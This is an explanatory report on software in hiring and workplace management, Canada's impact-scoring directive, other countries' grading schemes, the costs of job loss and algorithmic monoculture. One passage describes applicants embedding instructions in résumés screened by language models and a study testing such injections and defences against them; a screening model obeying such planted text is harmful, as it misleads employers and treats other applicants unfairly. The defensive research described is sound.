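# Grading automated decisions by impact, and human review of high-stakes AI decisions in employment

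## How is software used to decide who is hired, promoted or fired?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes through a score, ranking, filter or recommendation. Banks use automated decisions to grant credit, public agencies to sort benefit claims, and employers to choose among applicants and manage employees. Some of these decisions hardly matter, while others can leave a person without a livelihood, so a number of governments grade them by how much they can affect someone. Decisions with higher grades carry stricter duties, which often include human review. Hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal are usually graded near the top.

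Debates about these rules tend to confuse how much a decision matters to the person with whether a human reviewer improves it. A manager may add nothing by signing a dismissal, which matters greatly to the worker, but may well improve a shift rota that matters very little. Answering either question requires knowing at what point in an employment decision the software is used, which varies a good deal between employers.

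### One application, from advertisement to offer

When a woman applies to a large company for a job as a payroll clerk, software has probably already affected whether she saw the advertisement. Job boards and social networks choose which users see an advertisement, based partly on the audience the employer requests and partly on a prediction of who will click. Someone who never sees the advertisement doesn't apply, so the employer's records of rejected applicants don't include them. In a German survey by the staffing company Randstad (2025) and the ifo economic institute, 70% of the firms that used AI in recruiting used it to write job advertisements and 55% used it to place them.

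Her résumé then goes into an applicant tracking system, a database that breaks the document into fields such as employers, dates and qualifications. The employer can set filters on those fields. If the job requires a payroll certificate and she ticks "no", the system rejects her immediately. A filter like this is a rule that somebody typed in, perhaps years ago, and it needs no AI.

If she passes, software scores her against the job description and places her among the other applicants. Older tools mostly count matching keywords. Newer ones give the résumé to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask for an assessment. Unlike keyword counters, language models receive both instructions and evidence as text, so an applicant can slip an instruction into the résumé. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles,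 through six decision interfaces. It also tested résumés with embedded instructions, and requests from users who had no authority to change the screening rules. Explicit permission rules and separating résumé text from instructions made the models comply with such instructions and requests less often, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the context.

The applicant may next have an interview with no human interviewer. In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera, and software transcribes and scores the answers. In an AI-led interview, a conversational system asks the questions and follows up on the replies. By the offer stage, few candidates remain, a manager has usually met them, and software mostly contributes summaries or score comparisons.

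Employers' use of AI varies by hiring stage. AMOSA's *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026), a study by a labour-market observatory of Swiss cantons, found that of 663 employers, 10.9% used AI to write or improve advertisements, 3.6% to screen applications, 3.8% to prepare or evaluate interviews and 1.5% to support the final decision. American employers seem to use AI more in selection. In an August 2025 poll by the résumé-building site Resume.org, summarised in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*, 79% of the companies with AI in hiring used it to review résumés and 34% used it in interviews.

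### After hiring

Once someone is hired, software can set their shifts, time their work and provide data for their appraisal. This is usually called algorithmic management. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of software to instruct workers (schedules, tasks, clients), monitor them (working time, speed, location, the tone of calls and emails) or evaluate them (targets, rewards, sanctions, leaderboards).

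These uses feed into one another. A warehouse scanner records how long a worker takes on each item, software turns the times into a weekly rate, and the rate goes into an appraisal. Several low weeks trigger a warning. After enough warnings, a manager signs a dismissal based on a file compiled entirely by software. A run of high rates can likewise help a worker get promoted.

People can lose their work in fewer steps on gig platforms, the apps that hand out rides, deliveries or small jobs to mostly self-employed workers. A platform may deactivate a worker's account because of a low customer rating or suspected fraud. Whatever the platform calls this, it is close to being fired for the worker, who can't get jobs there without an account.

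Employers are somewhat more cautious about using software when the consequences are worse. In every country the OECD surveyed, fewer firms had software for sanctioning poor work than for rewarding good work (14% against 23% overall). Use was broadest in the US, where more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. The most common concern among managers who work with these tools, raised by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong.

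### What one score can do

Say the payroll applicant scores 71 out of 100. What the number does to her depends on how the employer has set things up.

If an employer sets an automatic cut-off at 75, the system rejects an applicant who scored 71 and nobody reads her résumé. This is a solely automated decision, one in which no person has a real influence on the outcome. Someone chose the cut-off, but that person knew nothing about her. If the system produces a ranked list instead, a recruiter sees all the applicants in order of score and starts at the top, but may open any of them. The score influences the recruiter but doesn't dictate the decision. The employer could also have the recruiter read every résumé and see the score as one piece of information among several. Both the list and the displayed score are decision support, in which a person uses the software's output and makes the final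 decision.

When a recruiter doesn't have time to read every application, a ranked list makes much of the choice that is formally the recruiter's. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter has time to read 50 résumés, the list works as a cut-off at position 50, and nobody reads the résumé at position 400. The employer never set this cut-off and may sincerely deny having one. It also changes with the recruiter's workload, since in a quiet week the recruiter might read as far as position 80. We therefore need to know how far down the list people read to tell whether a ranking supports a decision or makes it.

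### Two kinds of error

Selection software can reject a suitable person or accept an unsuitable one. Employers find out when it accepts an unsuitable person, because the person does badly in the interview or the job. They usually don't find out when it rejects a suitable one, because that person takes a job elsewhere and there is no record of how well they would have done.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well, and the tool ranks 35 of them in the top 50. The recruiter finds that 70% of the résumés they read are good and will probably think well of the tool, but never sees the 65 suitable people ranked lower. Even a perfect ranking would have left out 50 suitable people, because the recruiter reads only 50 résumés, so the tool's errors account for the other 15. Random order would have put only about five suitable people in the top 50, so the tool did much better than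 chance. The employer can't work out how many suitable people it missed, or how the tool compares with chance, unless it reads a sample of the résumés it passed over.

SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 56% of those who answered the question said their employers do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

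The ranking may also push down a group of applicants, such as women or older people. The result may be disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 applications has little chance of noticing this, but someone can detect it by comparing the groups' pass rates across all 1,000 applicants.

### Where a person can stand

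Employers who say that they keep a human in the process may mean quite different things by it.

In the strict sense, a human in the loop is a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect, such as a recruiter who confirms every rejection or a manager who signs dismissals. Either can override the software, or depart from its output, before the decision harms anyone. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes an employment lawyer, Michael Goldfarb, who wants this kind of approval for any firing or discipline, with a written reason. Approving every decision takes a lot of time in bulk hiring. At two minutes a case, 950 rejections take nearly 32 hours, and a tired approver is prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Approvers can also correct only the cases they see.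 A recruiter who approves only the shortlist can remove an unsuitable candidate but cannot rescue a suitable one ranked 400th.

A person can instead supervise many decisions without handling most of them individually. The supervisor monitors totals and samples, such as how many applicants the filter removed this week, whether pass rates differ between men and women, and whether a platform's fraud check has suddenly deactivated ten times the usual number of accounts. This reveals faults that affect thousands of cases, which someone reviewing one case at a time would probably miss. It doesn't help people who have already lost out, though, unless the supervisor reopens their cases.

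Finally, a person can review a decision afterwards if someone affected by it asks. This takes little staff time if few people ask, and those who do can provide facts the software never had. But they must know that there is something to contest. A driver whose account stops working knows at once, but a job applicant whom the software ranked 400th may not, because she gets the same email as other rejected applicants or no email at all.

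### How many employers use it

Estimates run from a few per cent of employers to 90%, and much of the spread comes from what the pollsters ask, and whom.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that only 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The most common use was in sales and marketing. The 18% covers all business functions, so the share of firms using AI in personnel work must be smaller. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

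Surveys of HR staff give higher numbers, presumably because firms that employ HR staff are rarely very small. In SHRM's sample, 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. The share using it in HR was 60% among the largest organisations and 33% among small ones.

Researchers at the Weizenbaum-Institut found that 18% of the German workplaces they surveyed in 2025 regularly used AI for personnel work, and another 7% were piloting it (*Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*). In a representative survey of 602 firms by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, 12% used AI to appraise performance, and 13% used it to assess workload, up from 6% in 2024 (*Jedes siebte Unternehmen schreibt Arbeitszeugnisse mit KI*, 2026). In Switzerland, AMOSA found that 13% of the firms it surveyed used AI at some stage of recruiting, as did just under a quarter of those with at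 least 250 staff, but its sample is not representative.

Broader definitions produce much larger shares. The OECD found algorithmic management in an average of 79% of firms in the four European countries it studied, 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. It counted any firm with at least one of the 15 uses, whether or not the software involved AI, so a program that allocates shifts was enough. A study for the European Commission, which Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews, used a narrower test and found that about a quarter of workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

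The highest figures for AI use in hiring alone come from commercial polls, which deserve the least weight. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR employees, 73% of whom said they use AI in hiring decisions. In the same poll, 65% said AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). Yet in another 2026 poll, by Resume Genius, only 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. A further 19% said it screens out some candidates by rules that humans set. Respondents in the first poll may have counted simple filters, such as one for a missing certificate, as rejection by AI. Both pollsters also have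 a commercial interest in the results, because worried applicants are their customers.

As of late 2026, it seems that a minority of employers use AI to judge applicants or staff, and that large employers do so much more often than small ones. Because large employers also receive many applications, the share of applicants judged by such software is probably well above the share of employers that use it.

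Applicants use AI too. AMOSA also surveyed 5,787 registered job seekers, weighted to be representative, and 65% had used AI in their search. Regular users received about 48% more interview invitations than non-users, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Employers estimated that 39% of the applications they received were written partly or wholly by AI. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links the spread of AI interviews in the United States to a surge in such applications. In Switzerland, only 12% of employers who receive AI-assisted applications had noticed more applicants per job, but about half said that the documents increasingly look alike. That similarity is a problem for a recruiter who can read only 50 of 1,000 applications, even if the number of applications doesn't grow.

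## How do governments grade an automated decision by its impact?

Governments that grade automated decisions assign each one an impact level based on how severe, lasting and reversible its effects are. Some use a questionnaire about the system, in which each answer carries points and the total determines the level. Others use a matrix, in which an assessor rates the severity and likelihood of a harm separately, and the two ratings together determine the level. The simplest method is to list sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, and apply stricter duties to every system with a listed use.

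Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire. It also publishes completed forms with the points for each answer, so outsiders can redo the sums.

### Which decisions Canada grades

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the agency that sets administrative rules for federal departments, launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. About 97 institutions must comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive does not cover private employers, the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces.

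Within those institutions, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Appointing someone to the public service is such a decision. Software that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation is also covered, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an officer decide or sign the result. One of the guide's examples is a résumé-screening tool that selects the best candidates for interview.

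The system does not have to use AI either. A filter that applies a manager's own idea of a good candidate is covered because it replaces judgement, while one that applies an age limit set by a regulation is not. The Public Service Commission's *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*, a guide for federal hiring managers, even treats software that detects AI-written answers as an automated assessment of the candidate. It discourages managers from using such detectors, partly because a false positive could have serious consequences for a candidate, who would have little recourse.

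### From answers to a level

A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts designing a system and again before launch, and publishes the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169. The table gives the maximum for each area, with invented scores for a hypothetical hiring tool.

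| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Maximum | Hypothetical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged groups, need for new legal authority | 22 | 11 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Explainability, learning during use, protected characteristics | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | Type of decision, such as employment | 8 | 1 |
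| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests; duration and reversibility | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 55 | 28 |
| **Total** | | **169** | **84** |

The mitigation answers give a second score, out of 77, for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department that scores at least 80% of those points, or 62, may deduct 15% from its raw impact score. Lower scores do not earn a partial deduction.

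The department then divides the score by 169, and the percentage determines the level. Each level also has a description of severity, duration and reversibility, but these descriptions aren't used to assign a system's level. The next table combines the current percentage bands with the descriptions and main duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

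| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Severity | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Duration | Brief | Short-term | Ongoing | Perpetual |
| Reversibility | Reversible | Likely reversible | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
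| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

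The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed a public notice at every level and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, it kept the rule that a person makes the final decision and added that people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At the lower levels, the system could still decide alone, but staff would check its quality and be able to override it.

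Even at Level III, it isn't obvious how much of a hiring process the rule covers. The 2023 text requires "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision. A recruiter who chooses one of the top 50 candidates has made the final decision about who gets the job, but it is harder to say whether anyone has made a final decision about the candidate ranked 400th.

### Changing one answer

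Suppose a department builds the hypothetical tool from the table to score applications for clerical jobs and reject the weakest. It has 50 mitigation points, too few for the deduction, so its score stays at 84. That is 49.7% of 169, which puts the tool at Level II. This level allows the software to reject applicants without anyone reading their résumés.

Suppose the department buys the same software from a company instead. In a real assessment from 2024, answering that a system's users had not developed it themselves added four points. If it still does, the total rises to 88, or 52.1%, and the tool moves to Level III, where a person must make the final decision, although nothing has changed for the applicants. This makes some sense, because a department probably knows less about software it has bought, but the extra points measure the department's knowledge and control and have little to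 do with the importance of the job.

The department could also return to Level II without changing the software. If it earned 12 more mitigation points, it would have 62 and could deduct 15%. The score would fall from 88 to 74.8, or 44.3% of the maximum, and a person would no longer have to make the decision. With the deduction, a system needs a raw score of about 60% to reach Level III, compared with 51% without it. Better audit trails and wider consultation may well reduce the risk of error, but they don't ensure that a person reads a rejected applicant's application.

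### A real hiring tool at Level I

The real assessment covered Knockri, a commercial system the Secretariat planned to try out on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Candidates record answers to set interview questions. The software transcribes each answer, compares it with a list of desirable behaviours, and scores it by the percentage of those behaviours the candidate mentioned. The Open Government Portal released the completed form on 28 February 2024.

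The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the pilot a raw impact score of 33. The maximum at the time was apparently 126, the figure in an earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. That would make the raw score 26.2%, barely inside Level II. But the pilot had 37 of the 46 mitigation points then available, or 80.4%, just enough for a deduction that lowered its score to 28, or 22%, and placed it at Level I. With one fewer mitigation point, it would have stayed at Level II and needed an outside expert's review and a notice to candidates.

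One of those 37 points was for a privacy impact assessment, which was expected to be complete in April 2024. The point was claimed on the basis that the system used or created personal information. Yet the form is also marked "No" for whether the system would use personal information as input data, although the input was recordings of candidates' voices. That answer added nothing to the risk score. The Secretariat has also published a *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*.

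The Secretariat also chose "little to no impact" for all five questions about the severity of the decision's effects, which covered rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment. On economic interests, it argued that people's prospects depend mainly on the labour market and that many candidates probably had jobs already. In two more answers, it described the effects as brief and reversible. These seven answers added seven points in total. Four other answers added 16 points: the users had not developed the system, it connected to other IT systems, and outsiders had collected both the training data and the input data.

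The pilot had substantial safeguards. A human resources adviser would review every candidate whatever the score, managers would treat the score as one of several inputs, and candidates could opt for an in-person assessment. These are good reasons to worry less about the software's mistakes, but they don't make a government job matter less to someone who is turned down for it. The safeguards also went beyond the directive's requirements, which would have allowed the software to decide alone at Level I.

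### Why a grave decision can score low

Because the points are added together, several minor answers can outweigh a serious one. In the current questionnaire, the whole impact area is worth 52 points, three fewer than the data area. A system with the worst answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 30.8% and be placed at Level II. To reach Level III without the deduction, it would need another 35 points from questions on other subjects, such as its data and algorithm. A real system would get some of these points, but severe and permanent harm to a person isn't enough by itself to guarantee that a human makes the decision.

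The 2023 text described each level entirely in terms of the decision's effects, which obscured the other factors that went into the score. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed adding the system's context, technology and data to the descriptions, so that they would better match what the questionnaire assesses. That would make the descriptions more accurate, but the level would still measure a project's overall risk, which depends only partly on how much the decision can hurt someone. Setting a minimum level for severe impacts would address the problem more directly. For example, any system with a "very high" answer on severity could be placed at Level III or above, whatever its total score.

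Departments also score themselves, and they have a reason to score low because higher levels mean more work. The start page of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, in the version used for the Knockri pilot, lists a minimum time of 35 minutes for about 80 questions. Under the current instructions, officials who don't know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that has never studied how its tool treats older applicants may therefore score lower than one that has studied it and found a problem.

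Peer review provides some check on a department's answers and the resulting level. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers start by checking the answers against other evidence and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. But departments choose their own reviewers, and peer review begins at Level II, so a system wrongly scored at Level I doesn't get the review most likely to catch the mistake. The main outside check on those systems is publication of the form, which can expose errors only if someone reads it.

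The cut-offs are also hard to defend. The bands divide the scale into quarters, and the Secretariat's account of the tool gives no reason why a person should become necessary at 51% rather than at 40% or 60%. The Secretariat has also adjusted the scoring, as the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports, and the maximum raw score has risen from 126 to 169. Knockri's 33 points would be 19.5% of the new maximum, though the new questions would probably have added to its score. Any grading scheme will treat some similar cases differently. This does less damage when the duties increase gradually, but in Canada the most important duty, to involve a person, takes effect all at once between Levels II and III.

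### Coverage and compliance

The directive originally covered only services to people outside the government, so a department could use software to judge its own employees without an assessment. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation paper by three Secretariat officials (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies), called this a key problem, though the paper didn't represent the government's official view. Reports of AI in government hiring had already led to calls for a wider scope. The government extended the directive to internal services in April 2023, and the current scope guide covers federal employees.

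The same officials counted only five published assessments since the directive took effect in 2019. They attributed this to the exemption for older systems and the pressure of the pandemic, but also thought that many institutions might not know about the directive. Breaking it could in principle lead to penalties, including financial ones for individuals, but the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action.

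By the fourth review, in late 2024, officials still wanted a way to verify that departments complied. They proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and that departments send the Secretariat a signed summary before launch. They also proposed ending the exclusion of bodies such as the offices of the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. Benoit Deshaies, who co-wrote the third review, told the World Privacy Forum that the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality, according to the Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Departments don't have to consult his team, but he thought those that did produced more robust assessments.

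In 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. Officials compiled it from impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records, which suggests that the assessments alone didn't cover every system. This doesn't prove widespread evasion, since many systems predate the directive or fall outside its scope. But the number of published assessments doesn't show how many automated decisions there are.

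### Matrices in Singapore and Germany

A matrix rates severity separately, so many harmless answers can't dilute it as they can in a questionnaire. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide whose second edition appeared in 2020, uses a matrix that rates the severity and probability of harm each as high or low. Organisations use the result to decide whether a person should approve each decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let it run alone. They are also meant to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practical.

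Hiring has no fixed position in this matrix. An employer that considers a wrongful rejection both serious and likely would have a person approve each decision. But nobody checks the employer's judgement, and the employer can easily make the probability look high or low by choosing which accurate figure to use. The recruiter in the earlier example missed 65 of the 100 suitable people among 1,000 applicants, so a suitable applicant had a 65% chance of being missed. Counting only the 15 misses that a perfect ranking would have avoided lowers the figure to 15%, and dividing those 15 by all 1,000 applicants lowers it to 1.5%.

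In 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, also combined severity and likelihood, but sorted systems into a five-level pyramid by their potential for harm. Systems on the bottom level need no special rules. The second level brings duties such as transparency and risk assessment, the third may add official approval before use, and the fourth may add continuous supervision by a public authority. Systems on the top level have an intolerable potential for harm, and the state should ban them wholly or in part.

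Hiring has no fixed level here either, because the grade depends on the system and how it is used. A tool that sorts applications for one small firm might belong on the second level. The same tool would probably belong higher if most large employers in an industry used it, because someone it rejected once might be rejected by all of them. The pyramid relies more on regulators inspecting the system than on a person reviewing each case. The commission's proposals were not binding, but the European Union later adopted a similar idea in its AI Act, with a list that includes most employment uses.

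### Lists in the United States and South Korea

American federal agencies use a single category, "high-impact AI", under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A system is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular system doesn't meet the definition.

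Agencies had a year to make high-impact systems comply with the memorandum or stop using them, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. They must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should, where appropriate, have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. This review happens on request after the decision, and the memorandum has no general rule requiring a person to decide first. The memorandum doesn't cover private employers, but Colorado's law does, with its own list of "consequential decisions".

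The "principal basis" test makes the American category narrower than the Canadian directive, which covers software that assists an officer at any point. An agency with a tool like Knockri could argue that one score among several inputs is not the principal basis of a hiring decision. Whether that is true depends on how managers use the score, which the agency may not know until it compares their decisions with the scores.

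South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to private businesses. It defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, including energy, health care, hiring and loan screening. Businesses must check whether a system qualifies, and can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm. If it does, they must manage its risks, prepare explanations of its results as far as is technically possible, protect users and have people supervise it. The Act doesn't require a person to make each hiring decision. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products or services that use it, so an employer that only uses a purchased tool may not be responsible for supervising it.

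A grade is easier to predict when it comes from a list of fields than from a score. An employer in a listed field knows that its hiring software needs attention, and can't lower the grade with an audit trail or a favourable guess about economic effects. But "hiring" covers both a program that rejects applicants and one that schedules their interviews. To distinguish them, lawmakers add conditions such as "principal basis" or "significantly affect", and the organisation that wants to use the software is usually the first to decide whether they apply.

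## Why are employment decisions treated as high-stakes, and are they all?

A law that lists employment as a sensitive field puts a dismissal and a rejected application in the same class, and sometimes a shift rota too. Whether they belong together depends on how serious their effects are. To grade this, Canada's level descriptions use severity (how much the person loses), duration and reversibility. In employment, it also matters how many people a decision or a faulty system affects, and how easily the person can find another employer, since those who can do so easily can recover much of the loss.

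### What losing a job costs

The best evidence concerns dismissal. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania earnings records to compare long-serving workers who left sharply shrinking firms with workers who kept their jobs. The leavers' long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year. The study focused on firms that shrank so much that a worker's own performance probably had little to do with leaving, because employers may otherwise lay off people who would have earned less anyway.

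Losing a job costs workers more when other jobs are hard to find. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national Social Security records for men with at least three years in the job at firms with 50 or more employees. Over 20 years, with later years discounted at 5% a year, men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) found losses three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, largely because workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job.

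But mass layoffs accounted for only about 8% of involuntary job losses in the United States between 2003 and 2012, according to *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025). Cederlöf also studied smaller layoffs, using a Swedish rule that the last people hired must be the first laid off. Workers just on either side of the cut-off are much alike, so the difference in their later earnings is probably due to the layoff. Those who lost their jobs earned about 40% less after one to two years but had caught up after seven, and only large layoffs caused permanent losses.

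Average losses also obscure large differences between workers. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) estimated that after workplace closures in Sweden, the worst-hit tenth of workers lost 50% of their annual earnings in the following year, while the least affected tenth lost 6%. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that most workers recovered quickly and that a small number of catastrophic losses drove the average. Age, education and gender explained little of the difference, so an employer could hardly predict who would suffer such losses.

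After a job loss, time out of work seems to matter most for later earnings. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, followed American workers who left shrinking firms and found new jobs within two years. Those who started a new job in the same quarter lost no earnings on average. Six years later, those who had been out of work for four quarters or more were still earning over $3,000 less per quarter. The harm of a dismissal therefore depends partly on how soon another employer hires the worker, which may depend on that employer's screening software.

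Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records for men who had worked for one employer from 1974 to 1979. Among those who then lost their jobs in mass layoffs, the death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the next year, and still 10–15% higher after 20 years. If that increase lasted, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The effect was small for men close to retirement.

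Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared the whole workforces of shrinking firms, including workers who stayed, and the results were consistent with their first ones. They thought the severe recession in Pennsylvania might make their estimates somewhat too high for a typical layoff. Of the European studies they cite, one found excess deaths in Sweden for up to four years, while another found none in Finland. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2021) found that men's job loss raised mortality among both the men and their partners.

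These studies justify a high grade for dismissal, but researchers chose mass layoffs partly to exclude people fired for poor performance, who are the people an appraisal system is most likely to affect. Fired workers may do worse than laid-off ones, because the next employer may hold the firing against them. Davis and von Wachter point out that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship.

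### From one rejection to many

None of this research measures the harm of a rejected application. Suppose the payroll applicant would have had a one in twenty chance of getting the job if a recruiter had read her résumé. If she is wrongly rejected at first screening, she loses only that chance, and she may well find a similar job within weeks. It would be a mistake to apply the figures for dismissal to her.

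But rejections can add up. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 30% of the time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, they all make the same decision, and the chance is 30%.

Employers might also use ten separate models that share a bias. Suppose one suitable applicant in ten has some harmless trait, such as a gap in her employment history, and each model rejects 80% of suitable applicants with the trait and about 24% of those without it. Each model still wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants overall.

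| Ten employers' software | Average rejections per suitable applicant | Rejected by all ten, per 100,000 suitable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Separate models, shared dislike | 3 | About 1,100 |
| One shared model | 3 | 30,000 |

The average applicant gets three rejections in every row, but the distribution of those rejections changes. No employer can see the change in its own records, which show the same 30% error rate each time.

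When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. They fear it will lead to outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components were enough to cause this. On standard fairness datasets, models that shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. An employer that avoids its competitors' vendor may therefore still end up in the table's middle row.

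Monoculture can harm employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms hiring one person each, one after the other. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that both share. In some cases each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. This can happen because the second firm repeats the shared ranking's mistakes instead of adding new information from an independent ranking.

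### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested the idea on real hiring software. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, a model compares an applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommends the applicant or doesn't. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days.

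Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would have produced. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people, but the rate was higher than expected at every number of applications.

For comparison, the team reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. There, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect, since the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and the team had to decide which fictitious résumés counted as the same person. Still, it suggests that ordinary hiring, with its mixture of methods, spreads rejections more evenly than a single vendor does.

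To test whether the unlucky applicants could have done better by applying more widely, the team ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, though passing meant only that a recruiter might look at the application. When the simulated applicants kept to jobs that people with similar applications had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below one in 1,000. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

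Bommasani and colleagues showed that rejections cluster on the same applicants, but not how much of that clustering is unjust. Ten employers should all reject someone who can't do the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't say how many of the rejections were mistakes. They also counted "not recommended" as a rejection without knowing what each employer did next.

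### Does clustering leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. Raghavan helped start the debate by co-writing the 2021 model, so the paper is partly a reconsideration. Their main argument is that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whatever software the employers use. When employers share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so a rejection by one doesn't mean a rejection by all.

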